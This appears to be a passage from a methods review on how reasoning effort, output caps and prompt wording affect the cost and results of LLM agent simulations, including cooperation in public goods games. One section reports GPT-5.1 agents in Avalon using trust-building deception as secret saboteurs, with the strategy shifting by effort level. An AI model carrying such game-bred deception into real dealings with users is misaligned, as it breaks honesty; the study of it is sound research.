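Training can also leave a model unable to stop reasoning on some prompts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that small Qwen models with built-in reasoning sometimes never generated the marker that ends the reasoning, so the developers had to force an end after 32,000 tokens.

The effort setting acts on top of this training. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gives the average output per move for two OpenAI models playing noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent:

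| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 351 | 763 | 1,899 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1,055 | 3,527 | 7,248 |

GPT-5 nano wrote more at low effort than the larger GPT-5 mini did at medium, so researchers can't assume that "low" means the same amount of reasoning in different models. Nano still played much worse at those settings, with 73% of its moves optimal compared with 89% for mini. Between low and high effort, the share of optimal moves rose from 76% to 92% for mini and from 73% to 88% for nano.

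Hu and Wang got a very different result from the same kind of setting. On arithmetic, the gpt-oss models reasoned for about as long at high effort as at low. Effort made more difference on other tasks, but still much less than the choice of task did. They conclude that effort sets a ceiling, which doesn't affect reasoning that would have ended well below it. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, after testing eight newer models on mathematics, science and programming. Models used far more tokens at higher effort, even on tasks they solved at every level, and the paper describes the setting as closer to a fixed multiplier than to an upper limit.

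Both findings may be correct for the models tested, because developers implement the setting differently. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the prompt, whereas the Chinese developer Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. The software that runs Qwen3 interrupts the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore need to measure token counts for the model and game they are studying.

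Effort can also change how many replies an agent produces. On one programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at the highest level tested. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably reduce the number of calls. On tasks it solved at both settings, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. The number of replies can vary this way in open-ended simulations, where agents search, send messages or use tools until they decide they have finished, but not in games where the harness prompts for exactly one action per round.

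### When a cap cuts off the reasoning

When a model has built-in reasoning, its reasoning and its action usually share one output cap. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning. With a cap of 512 tokens, the model solved 93.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K without reasoning and 56.9% with it. With a cap of 256 tokens, the figures were 87.5% and 18.0%, and 98.6% of the replies with reasoning hit the cap.

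The model hadn't become worse at maths. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the replies with reasoning finished in time, and 99.0% of those were correct. Only 31.8% of the others were. Nie and colleagues write the overall accuracy as

accuracy = *F* · *α*<sub>finished</sub> + (1 − *F*) · *α*<sub>cut off</sub>

where *F* is the share of replies that finish. With these numbers it gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%, which matches the measured score.

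The two modes reached equal accuracy only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, although replies with reasoning averaged 744 tokens at that cap. A cap has to be high enough for the longest replies, so one set a little above the average will cut off many replies. This problem can be worse with a larger model. At a cap of 512 tokens, only 0.7% of replies from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model finished, and its accuracy with reasoning was 18.4%.

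A simulation can record a reply cut off by the cap as the agent's choice, whereas a maths benchmark marks it wrong. Nie and colleagues' software scored unfinished replies by looking for a marked answer and, if there was none, taking the last number in the text. If a simulation of the two-thirds game used the same method, the Qwen2-72B agent that worked through 33.33, 22.22 and 14.81 would be recorded as a level-1 player who guessed 33.33 if the cap cut it off after the first multiplication. Discarding unfinished replies could also bias the results, because it removes the agents that reasoned longest, and these may have chosen differently from the rest.

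*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training and testing reasoning models, recommends counting how many replies hit the cap before trusting any score. If many did, the obvious remedy is a higher cap. Nie and colleagues also tested separate budgets for reasoning and answering. They stopped the reasoning at its limit and passed the unfinished text to a second call for the answer. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, this raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.0% with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) cut reasoning off after 512 tokens and allowed 1,500 more for the answer. In the six tests where a plain 512-token cap had cut off a large share of replies, that share fell by 26 to 98 percentage points.

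With separate budgets, the agent almost always gives an action, but it may not be the one it would have chosen with room to finish reasoning.

### Asking for shorter reasoning

A prompt can ask for brevity instead. Lee, Che and Peng (2025) compared 31 such prompts in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, including requests to be concise, limits on words or steps, and several kinds of note-like writing. One prompt told the model not to use proper grammar, and a reply began "lemme help u with this". These are some of the results on a set of advanced mathematics questions:

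| Instruction | GPT-4o: tokens | GPT-4o: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 10 | 42% | 8 | 48% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% | 324 | 81% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% | 227 | 78% |
| Only bullet points | 185 | 75% | 167 | 76% |
| Only numbers or equations | 222 | 79% | 130 | 77% |
| No proper grammar | 189 | 79% | 173 | 77% |

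Lee and colleagues estimate a possible saving of up to 60% without much loss of accuracy. No instruction was best for every model. Restricting Llama 3.3 70B to numbers and equations lowered its accuracy from 74% to 63%. The models also did not keep exactly to the limits, so asking for at most 50 words shortens replies on average, but the harness still needs a cap.

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call token complexity. A model answers a given question correctly if its reply reaches a minimum number of tokens, *τ*, whatever the style of the reply. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right under nearly every prompt that produced more than about 53 tokens and wrong under those that produced fewer. A single threshold per question correctly classified about 90% or more of the answers as right or wrong. Replies can therefore be shortened to *τ*, but no further, without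 making the answer wrong, and an ideal method would shorten replies to easy questions the most.

Shortening an agent's response can also cut necessary work. Weinberger and Hozez tested a prompt that set a narrow scope and told the agent when to stop. It did no harm on clearly specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, agents with this prompt failed three of five runs because they hadn't opened the file that contained the requirements. Agents with the plain prompt failed none of their five runs.

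Sun and colleagues save tokens by starting at the lowest effort and repeating the task at the highest only if a check shows that the answer is wrong. For every model and benchmark, the success rate was at least as high as with the highest effort throughout. Simulated choices can't be checked this way because there is no answer key for whether an agent should have cooperated.

### Whether shorter reasoning leaves the choice alone

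The lack of a single correct answer also undermines the case for concise prompts in simulations. On a maths question, every sound line of reasoning leads to the same answer, so a model can leave out much of the text and still reach it. In a game, two sound lines of reasoning can lead to different actions, and the reasoning in a shortened reply may not be typical of the longer replies. For example, a responder in the ultimatum game that may write only numbers can compare an offer of 10 with the 0 it would get by rejecting, but it can't write that the offer is insulting.

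In *SimpleToM*, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4o an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and it predicted the characters' behaviour correctly in 62.8% of stories. When they added a sentence telling it to think about what each person is aware of, the figure rose to 87.4%. A prompt that saves tokens by making the model skip this reasoning could lose the gain.

There is some direct evidence that the amount of reasoning affects strategic choices in public goods games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o cooperated much less when they had it work through more steps. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that o3-mini's contributions followed a different pattern at high reasoning effort than at lower levels.

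In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) tested GPT-5.1 at three effort settings in the board game Avalon. The average decision took 7.5 seconds at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. Two of the game's five players are secretly evil and try to make the group's missions fail. They can sabotage missions from the start or let early ones succeed to gain trust. Evil players let early missions succeed in none of the six games at low effort, five of six at medium and four of six at high.

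The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. In 76 other five-player games at low effort, evil players used this strategy 36% of the time, and at that rate six games would all lack it by chance about 7% of the time. Still, 36% is well below the 75% for medium and high effort combined. A researcher who lowered the effort to save tokens might therefore get a different kind of deception, and a test of accuracy would not detect the change.

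Ellawela changed a setting, and Li and Shirado changed the number of steps. Neither experiment tested whether choices stay the same under the simplest measure, adding "be concise" to a step-by-step prompt. A researcher can test this before the main simulation by running the prompt with and without those words on the same decisions and comparing the full distributions of actions. The pilot needs about 390 independent decisions under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the cooperation rate from 50% to 40% at the 5% significance level.

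## From tokens to running time and money

Providers charge by the token, with one price for text that a model reads and a higher price for text that it writes. If every agent acts once per round, a simulation costs

cost = agents × rounds × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are averages per action. Hidden reasoning counts as output. A second call to extract the action adds its own input and output to the brackets.

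A step-by-step instruction adds a handful of input tokens and a lot of output. How much this raises the bill depends on the length of the prompt. Suppose that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and that the instruction lengthens the average reply from 2 tokens to 300, the same 150-fold increase as in AgentScope. Measured in the price of one input token, an action then costs:

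| Prompt length | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 110 | 1,600 | 14.5 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,010 | 2,500 | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 tokens | 10,010 | 11,500 | 1.15 times |

The two-thirds game has a prompt of about 100 tokens, but simulations in which agents have biographies and memories use much longer prompts. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 4.21 million input tokens and 0.31 million output tokens for three agents who lived in a virtual town for two simulated days. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, output would make up only 27% of that bill.

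### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

Output costs more because a model has to write its tokens one after another. It can read a 100-token prompt in one pass, since all the tokens are already there and the processor can work on them at the same time, but a 300-token reply takes 300 passes. In every pass the processor fetches all the model's parameters from memory. For Llama3-8B these take up about 16 gigabytes, and the A100 chips that Pan and colleagues used can fetch roughly 2,000 gigabytes a second. A pass therefore takes at least 8 milliseconds, and a 300-token reply at least 2.4 seconds.

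Servers reduce the cost by batching, which means generating many replies at once. The server can then fetch the parameters once to produce the next token of hundreds of replies. Batching makes each token cheaper but doesn't make any one reply faster, since a 300-token reply still needs 300 passes. Memory limits the size of a batch because the server must store intermediate results for every token of every unfinished reply. Long replies use more of this memory, and for longer.

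Prompt caching reduces the computation needed to process input tokens. The server stores the intermediate results for a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt opens with the same text. The match has to start at the first token, and it ends at the first difference. If a harness puts each agent's name at the top of the prompt, the agents can't share the cached rules. The harness should put the rules first, followed by the role, the history and the question.

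With a hosted model, writing speed sets a minimum running time. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists that model's speed as about 77 output tokens per second. All the agents in a round can write at the same time, but each round has to wait for the previous one. At 800 output tokens per action, 20 rounds take at least about 3.5 minutes, whether there are ten agents or a thousand. Providers also limit simultaneous requests. The limit for DeepSeek's V4 Pro model is 500, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, so a thousand agents would have to act in at least two groups.

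### Why the million-agent run took only seven times as long

In AgentScope, the step-by-step prompt raised output more than 150-fold but running time only from 12 minutes to 85. A simple illustrative calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that running time consists of a fixed part *F*, the same under both prompts, and a part proportional to output, which takes *w* minutes under the direct prompt. Then

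*F* + *w* = 12

*F* + 150*w* = 85

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 149*w* = 73, so *w* is about 0.5 minutes and *F* about 11.5. The agents spent about half a minute of the 12-minute run writing under the direct prompt, and about 73.5 minutes of the 85-minute run under the step-by-step prompt. Writing took 150 times as long, but the total time rose by much less because writing was a very small part of the run under the direct prompt.

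The calculation finds two unknowns from two measurements, so it would fit any numbers and can't test the assumption that time rises in proportion to output. It also assumes that the fixed part is the same under both prompts, which isn't quite right. Each agent's second call processes the reply from the first, and the step-by-step prompt makes that reply hundreds of tokens longer, so some of the extra 73 minutes went on processing input. The 150-fold figure may also leave out the second call's output. If that output is always about as long as a direct reply, total output rose about 75-fold, and the fixed part comes to 11.0 minutes instead of 11.5.

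The platform accounts for little of the fixed part, since the run that replaced model calls with one-second pauses took only 40 seconds. (The same pauses take about 12 days when run one after another, and 8.6 hours with Python's standard method for overlapping them.) Most of the remaining time probably went on receiving and reading two million prompts. Finishing those in 12 minutes means handling about 2,800 calls a second, or 87 for each of the 32 copies of Llama3-8B.

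Extra machines shorten a run without making it cheaper. With Llama3-70B and the step-by-step prompt, 10,000 agents took 22 minutes on one machine and 5.6 minutes on four, or about 22 machine-minutes either way. A researcher renting machines by the hour would have paid about seven times as much for the million-agent run with the step-by-step prompt as without it. At the token prices assumed in the table above, the step-by-step run would have cost nearly 15 times as much.

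### What happens to the reasoning after each round

After an agent has acted, the harness can discard its reasoning, keep it in that agent's own history, or show it to other agents. This choice can affect the bill more than the original instruction does, because the model rereads the whole history in every later round.

Let *b* be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt, and *s* the number that the results of each past round add. In round *t* the history covers *t* − 1 rounds. Over *T* rounds, each agent therefore reads

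*Tb* + *s* · *T*(*T* − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with roughly the square of the number of rounds, so a simulation that runs twice as long needs about four times as many history tokens. If each agent keeps its own reasoning of *r* tokens per round, *s* becomes *s* + *r*. If all *N* agents see everyone's reasoning, *s* becomes *s* + *Nr*, and the population's total input then grows with the square of *N* as well.

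The next table applies this to 1,000 agents over 20 rounds, with *b* = 600, *s* = 40 and *r* = 300.

| What the harness does with the reasoning | Input per agent | Input for all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discards it | 19,600 | 19.6 million |
| Keeps it in the agent's own history | 76,600 | 76.6 million |
| Shows it to everyone in a group of four | 247,600 | 247.6 million |
| Shows it to all 1,000 agents | 57.0 million | 57.0 billion |

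The agents write the same 6 million tokens in every row. The last row is not feasible with current models. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, and the prompt would exceed that in round 5.

If each agent's own reasoning stays in its context, the model rereads each reasoning token an average of 9.5 times after writing it. When output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, this rereading costs nearly twice as much as the writing. The choice of whose reasoning to show each agent also determines what the agents know. Human players remember some of their own reasons but can't read anyone else's, so showing the reasoning to the whole group simulates a different situation, and it also costs more.

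### A thousand agents over 20 rounds

The simulation in the first row of that table, where the harness discards the reasoning, takes 20,000 calls and 19.6 million input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives $2 and $10 for an open-weight model.

Fable 5.2 always reasons before answering, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning can only be set to low, medium or max, so neither price can be applied to a two-token reply alone. The example therefore assumes 500 hidden reasoning tokens per action, close to the 536 that o1-preview averaged in *SimpleToM*, and that a step-by-step prompt doesn't change this number. It also includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can answer with its reasoning switched off, at its peak price from September 2026.

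| Model | Input / output price per million | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, 500 hidden tokens | $8 / $40 | $558 | $797 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 500 hidden tokens | $2 / $10 | $140 | $199 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no hidden reasoning | $1.32 / $3.96 | $26 | $50 |

With the step-by-step prompt, Fable 5.2 costs $796.80, which covers 19.6 million input tokens at $8 per million and 16 million output tokens (20,000 replies of 800 tokens each) at $40 per million. The prompt nearly doubles the bill for V4 Pro but adds only 43% for the other two models, because their bills already included hidden reasoning.

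The cost depends heavily on the assumed 500 tokens. If Fable 5.2 produced 5,000 hidden tokens per action, the direct version would cost about $4,160 and the step-by-step version about $4,400, a difference of 6%. With a model like this, the effort setting is likely to affect the cost far more than the wording of the prompt. Models also vary in how many tokens they produce. In its standard set of tests, Artificial Analysis counted 150 million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. A pilot of a few dozen calls will therefore give a better cost estimate than a price list.

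Anthropic charged half price for batch jobs on its 5.1 models, and Moonshot AI charges 60% of the standard price for jobs that don't need an immediate response. That would bring the step-by-step run on Kimi down to about $120. But the agents in each round need the results of the previous one, so a 20-round simulation takes 20 jobs, each submitted after the last has finished. A researcher who plans 50 runs can submit the same round of all 50 as one job. DeepSeek halves its prices outside seven peak hours on weekdays, which requires no change to the simulation.

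Caching helps most when the history is long. According to Anthropic, reading cached text on Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the normal input price, and storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price. When each agent keeps its own reasoning, its prompt begins with almost all of its prompt from the previous round. If each round starts before the cache expires and the provider caches prompts this short, the 76.6 million input tokens cost about $85 instead of $613.

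With caching, following the usual advice to limit history length can raise costs. If each agent sees only the last five rounds, input falls from 76.6 to 40.9 million tokens. But from round 7 onwards, the oldest round drops out of the prompt each time, which shifts all the text after the fixed part. The cache then matches only the fixed part, and the input costs about $216, more than twice as much as with the full history.

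### Deeper reasoning or more runs

If a run with reasoning costs *c* times as much as one without, a fixed budget buys 1/*c* as many runs. The standard error of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to be off by chance, is *σ*/√*n* for *n* independent runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, so it grows by a factor of √*c*. Doubling the cost of a run raises the standard error by 41%, and quadrupling the cost doubles it.

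Reasoning can still be worth the money if it removes bias, meaning the part of the error that stays the same however many runs there are. The expected squared error of an estimate is bias² + *σ*²/*n*. Suppose the budget buys *n* runs without reasoning and *n*/*c* with it, and *σ* is the same in both cases. Reasoning gives the smaller error only if

bias² without reasoning − bias² with reasoning > (*c* − 1) · *σ*²/*n*

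For example, a researcher might use a simulation to estimate how often people would cooperate. Each run ends in either cooperation or conflict, about equally often, so *σ* is 50 percentage points. Prompting the agents directly biases the estimate by 4 points, prompting them to reason step by step leaves it unbiased, and *c* is 4.

| Budget | Typical error, direct prompt | Typical error, step-by-step prompt |
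|---|---|---|
| 400 direct runs or 100 with reasoning | 4.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 4,000 direct runs or 1,000 with reasoning | 4.1 points | 1.6 points |

With the small budget, the agents given the direct prompt produce slightly better estimates despite their bias. With ten times the budget, chance matters much less, and nearly all of the direct prompt's remaining error is bias. A small project should therefore usually spend its budget on more runs, while a large one can afford to spend on reasoning if reasoning does reduce the bias.

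Trencsenyi and colleagues ranked their agent designs from simple to elaborate and expected the elaborate ones to come steadily closer to the average human level of reasoning. They found only a weak correlation in that direction, and it was not statistically significant. The most elaborate Haiku design came within 0.02 levels of the human average, but Sonnet tended to move further away as its design became more elaborate. Without human data for comparison, a researcher can't know whether the extra tokens make the simulation more accurate or just bias it differently.

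Researchers often use simulations to measure how much a change in the rules alters behaviour. If the agents cooperate 4 points too often both before and after the change, the bias cancels out of the difference, and the money is better spent on more runs with a direct prompt. The bias doesn't cancel if reasoning changes how the agents respond to the new rules.

### Copies of a model as a sample of people

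The formula for the standard error assumes independent observations. A thousand agents in one simulated market don't meet that assumption, because they react to the same prices and to one another. If the choices of any two agents in a run have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* agents carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.05, this comes to about 20. The safe course is to count the whole run as one observation, and to buy more runs instead of more agents per run.

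If agents never interact and share the same model and prompt, their replies are independent draws from the model's distribution of choices, not the human one. Running more agents therefore gives a more precise estimate of what the model does, but doesn't bring the results closer to human choices. The direct-prompt agents on Qwen2-72B guessed about 50.6 on average, whereas people's first guesses average about 37.

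Human subjects also differ in experience, mood and understanding of the rules, whereas copies of a model differ only in their prompts and in the random choice of tokens. This randomness may change less than it seems to. When Yu and colleagues ran their three-agent town repeatedly, the agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity. The researchers concluded that random token choice mainly varied the wording of the agents' plans and had little effect on what they did. They got a wider range of activities by putting random events from an agent's memory into its prompt. One agent, reminded that the toilet was free, added cleaning it to her preparations for a party. Average token use was 1.48 million with these reminders and 1.42 million without them, so in this case varying the prompts added variety with far fewer extra tokens than more runs would have needed.

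### Cheaper designs

The virtual town came from an earlier project, Generative Agents (2023), whose 25 agents planned their days in detail and cost thousands of dollars to run. Yu and colleagues noticed that much of this money went on routine decisions, such as brushing teeth, that the model made afresh every morning. They had the harness store each plan with the actions the model had worked out for it. When an agent's new plan closely resembled a stored one and the objects it required were available, the harness reused the stored actions without calling the model. Yu and colleagues also replaced the roughly 2,000 tokens of memories in each conversation prompt with a summary of about 100 tokens.

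| Simulation | Tokens compared with the original design |
|---|---|
| Three-agent town, stored plans only | 40.2% |
| Three-agent town, shorter memories only | 58.6% |
| Three-agent town, both | 31.1% |
| 25-agent town, both | 42.7% |
| One agent doing household tasks | 3.4% |

The larger town saved less because agents met more often, and each meeting could lead to new reactions and reflections that still required calls to the model. In the household simulation, the model rated the agent's tasks as 85% complete, compared with 87% in the original design. GPT-4 rated the behaviour in the town as about as human-like as before, but a language model's rating is weak evidence of how human-like behaviour is.

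These savings were measured in 2024 on older models, and they apply once earlier runs have built up a store of plans. Reusing plans also works with newer models, but not for every kind of decision. An agent can reuse its plan for brushing its teeth each morning, but two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma may be described in nearly identical words and differ only in whether the partner has just defected. Reusing the old action would then remove the response that the simulation is meant to measure.

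A harness can also generate reasoning once and share it. Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, had the expensive model o1 write a general strategy for a block-stacking puzzle and gave it to the cheaper o1-mini. Averaged over three strategies, o1-mini's success rate on the first attempt rose from 30% to 46%, and its reasoning cost fell by about 30%. A strategy the researchers wrote themselves raised o1-mini's success rate to 98%, above o1's 88%.

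The puzzle has correct solutions, so every agent can follow the same good advice without harm. But in a simulation, a shared strategy replaces the varied reasoning that agents might have written themselves, and a thousand agents then follow whatever that strategy happened to recommend. Even the three strategies o1 wrote led to quite different first-attempt success rates of 56%, 50% and 32%. A researcher using this method should have the strong model write many strategies and distribute them among the agents.

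Agents could also reason only in the rounds that matter most. If the V4 Pro agents in the worked example reasoned in five of the 20 rounds, the bill would fall from $50 to about $32. The saving is modest because input makes up $26 of the bill. Choosing the rounds is difficult. If the harness switches reasoning on whenever a partner defects, the researcher cannot tell whether an agent changed its behaviour because of the defection or because it had started to reason. Fixing the rounds in advance, and using the same ones in every condition, avoids this problem.

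Using a smaller model for minor characters lowers the cost per token, but it also changes the mix of models in the population. In Pan and colleagues' mixed game, the average that agents were trying to guess depended on how many of them ran on each model. A smaller model is sometimes the better stand-in for a person, as in the two-player guessing game of Trencsenyi and colleagues, where Haiku was closer to human players overall than the larger Sonnet. In that game, a second call per agent added to the cost but did not significantly change how close the agent came to people's level of reasoning.

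They also tested an agent that uses a learning formula from economics instead of a language model and costs almost nothing to run. Its guesses were on average 22.3 points from the human distribution, almost the same as the plainest Haiku agent's 22.1. In a simple numerical game, a formula like this is worth trying before paying for tokens.

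## Cooperation in social dilemmas

Li and Shirado ran the most direct test of step-by-step prompting in a social dilemma, having GPT-4o play a single round of a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and contributes all or none of them, and the experimenter doubles the pot before dividing it equally. A player who contributes therefore loses a net 50 points and gives each of the others 50.

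Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered without reasoning. When it first had to write five or six reasoning steps, it contributed about 60% less often, and with 15 steps the cooperation rate was 33%. They also tested reflection, in which the model sees its first answer and is told, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Reflection lowered the cooperation rate by 57.7%, to about 40%.

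### What GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning steps

Li and Shirado treat the number of steps as a measure of how much the model deliberates, but they fixed only that number and left GPT-4o to generate the content of each step. In the five-step example they published, it clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of cooperating, analysed those of defecting, compared the outcomes, and finally set out to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The instructions for the game don't mention self-interest or set any goal, and they end by describing preferable strategies, trust and future interaction as uncertain. Once an agent has written that it must ensure its self-interest, it has more or less committed to keeping its points.

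The experiment therefore changed both how much the agent wrote and what it wrote about. The results for different numbers of steps suggest that the content mattered more. If the amount of reasoning had caused the fall in cooperation, 15 steps should have reduced it much further than five or six did, but the rate was already below 40% with five or six. A better test would keep the number of steps constant and vary their topic, for example by having half of the agents work out what they would earn themselves and the other half what the group would earn.

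Some smaller differences between the conditions also complicate the comparison. The agents with reasoning steps had to reply in a structured data format, whereas the others answered in plain text. When a reply had the wrong number of steps, the researchers asked again until the number was right, which may have filtered out some kinds of reasoning. The cooperative choice was always Option A, so a model with a habit of picking the first option would look cooperative until reasoning broke the habit. (Option order can't explain everything, because reasoning models also gave away less in a game where the agent names an amount.)

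The reflection result is also hard to interpret because almost all of the first answers were cooperative, so nearly any change of answer, whatever its cause, would lower the cooperation rate. Asking a model to answer again may imply that its first answer was wrong.

These objections apply to the broader conclusion that deliberation in itself makes agents selfish. The fall from 96% to 33% is still real for a researcher running GPT-4o agents, because GPT-4o wrote that reasoning without any prompting about self-interest, and its choices changed.

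### The comparison with human intuition

Li and Shirado took the title of their paper from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, a 2012 study of people by Rand, Greene and Nowak. In that study, people who decided quickly were more likely to contribute their money to a public good than people who took longer. Rand and his co-authors concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection allows them to suppress the impulse.

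That conclusion is still disputed. Li and Shirado acknowledge that later experiments on people produced mixed results, and one study they cite, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), found that extreme time pressure favoured selfish choices. The human pattern is therefore too uncertain to be a benchmark for the models.

The analogy is also weak because a model's immediate answer depends on what its developer trained it to say, whereas a person under time pressure still has moral habits, fears and a rough idea of the payoffs. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback rewards cooperative answers, while reasoning techniques partly come from work on games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. If this explanation is right, models with different training should differ in how often they cooperate when they answer immediately. They do differ, and DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning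 model, cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

Affonso cites reviews of human experiments in which people cooperated in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributed about 38% of their endowments in public goods games. GPT-4o's 96% is well above both.

### Five pairs of models in six games

Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. Besides the public goods game, they used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the agent has 100 points and chooses how many to give to a partner who has none. They ran every model 100 times in each game. The figures below show the result without built-in reasoning first.

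| Models compared | Same model? | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | No | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | No | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | No | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on | Yes | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |
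| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off / on | Yes | 50% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 64% / 0% |

Cooperation is lower with reasoning in every pair and every game. The size of the drop varies widely, even in the two rows where the researchers only switched a setting. With reasoning, Qwen3-30B went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 100% to 96%. The effect seems to depend more on what a model tends to write about a dilemma than on whether it writes out its reasoning.

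The other three games measured willingness to punish. In the ultimatum game, agents named the lowest offer they would accept. In second-party punishment, the agent had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and could give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, the agent saw one player take points from another and could give up 6 points to take 30 from the offender. In these games o1 punished less than GPT-4o, most clearly in the third-party game, where its punishment rate was 59%, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

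The DeepSeek results suggest that reasoning does not simply make agents maximise their own points. R1 never contributed to the public good or cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the third-party game it gave up 6 points to punish the offender in all 100 trials. An agent that cared only about its own points would have kept them. R1 also demanded higher offers than V3 in the ultimatum game, with an average of 22 points compared with 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also demanded slightly more with reasoning than without it.

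### Ten rounds in mixed groups

Li and Shirado tested whether free-riding is still advantageous over repeated rounds by having groups of four agents, in every mix of GPT-4o and o1, play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. Each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total.

These totals appear to leave out the points that players received at the start of each round, which makes the relative gap look larger than it was. Four players with 100 points in each of ten rounds receive 4,000 points. If they always contribute everything, doubling adds another 4,000. The GPT-4o groups' 3,932 is 98% of that gain, and the o1 groups' 740 is 18.5%, which fits their cooperation rate of about 20%. With the starting points included, the totals would be 7,932 and 4,740, so the GPT-4o groups ended up with about 67% more,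 not five times as much.

In mixed groups, o1 agents tended to earn more than GPT-4o agents, at least in the early rounds, by keeping their own points and sharing in the others' contributions. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less and less. In groups with two agents of each kind, the cooperation rate began at 57.5% and settled below 50%. The o1 agents became slightly more cooperative when grouped with GPT-4o agents, but not enough to offset this decline. Giving reasoning to only some of the agents in a simulation is therefore likely to change how the others behave as well, since they respond to what the reasoning agents do.

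### A choice between two institutions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* put agents in a richer version of the public goods game, adapted from an experiment with people. Seven agents played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, then played a public goods game with the other members of its institution. Each agent had 20 tokens for the game, and the multiplier was 1.6. Members of the institution with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the target.

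Sanctions create a second dilemma. Everyone benefits if somebody punishes free-riders, but punishing them lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a selfish agent would leave it to others.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the institution with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
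| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. They also sustained cooperation differently from people, who punished more than they rewarded. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

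The paper's subtitle, which says that reasoning models "become free-riders", describes o1-mini well, since its contributions declined over the rounds to zero. But o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly stayed near 10 tokens, half of its endowment, whatever happened. At medium effort it always contributed more than 5 tokens. The agents on o1-preview, and on o3-mini at high effort, swung between large and very small contributions.

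The three o3-mini rows are the only ones that compare the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, and they go against the paper's main finding. The average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. This is weak evidence, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run, while the other two are averages of five. Despite contributing more, the high-effort agents earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment is the likely cause, since each use destroys four tokens in total, and these agents used it more, relative to rewards, than any other model in the experiment.

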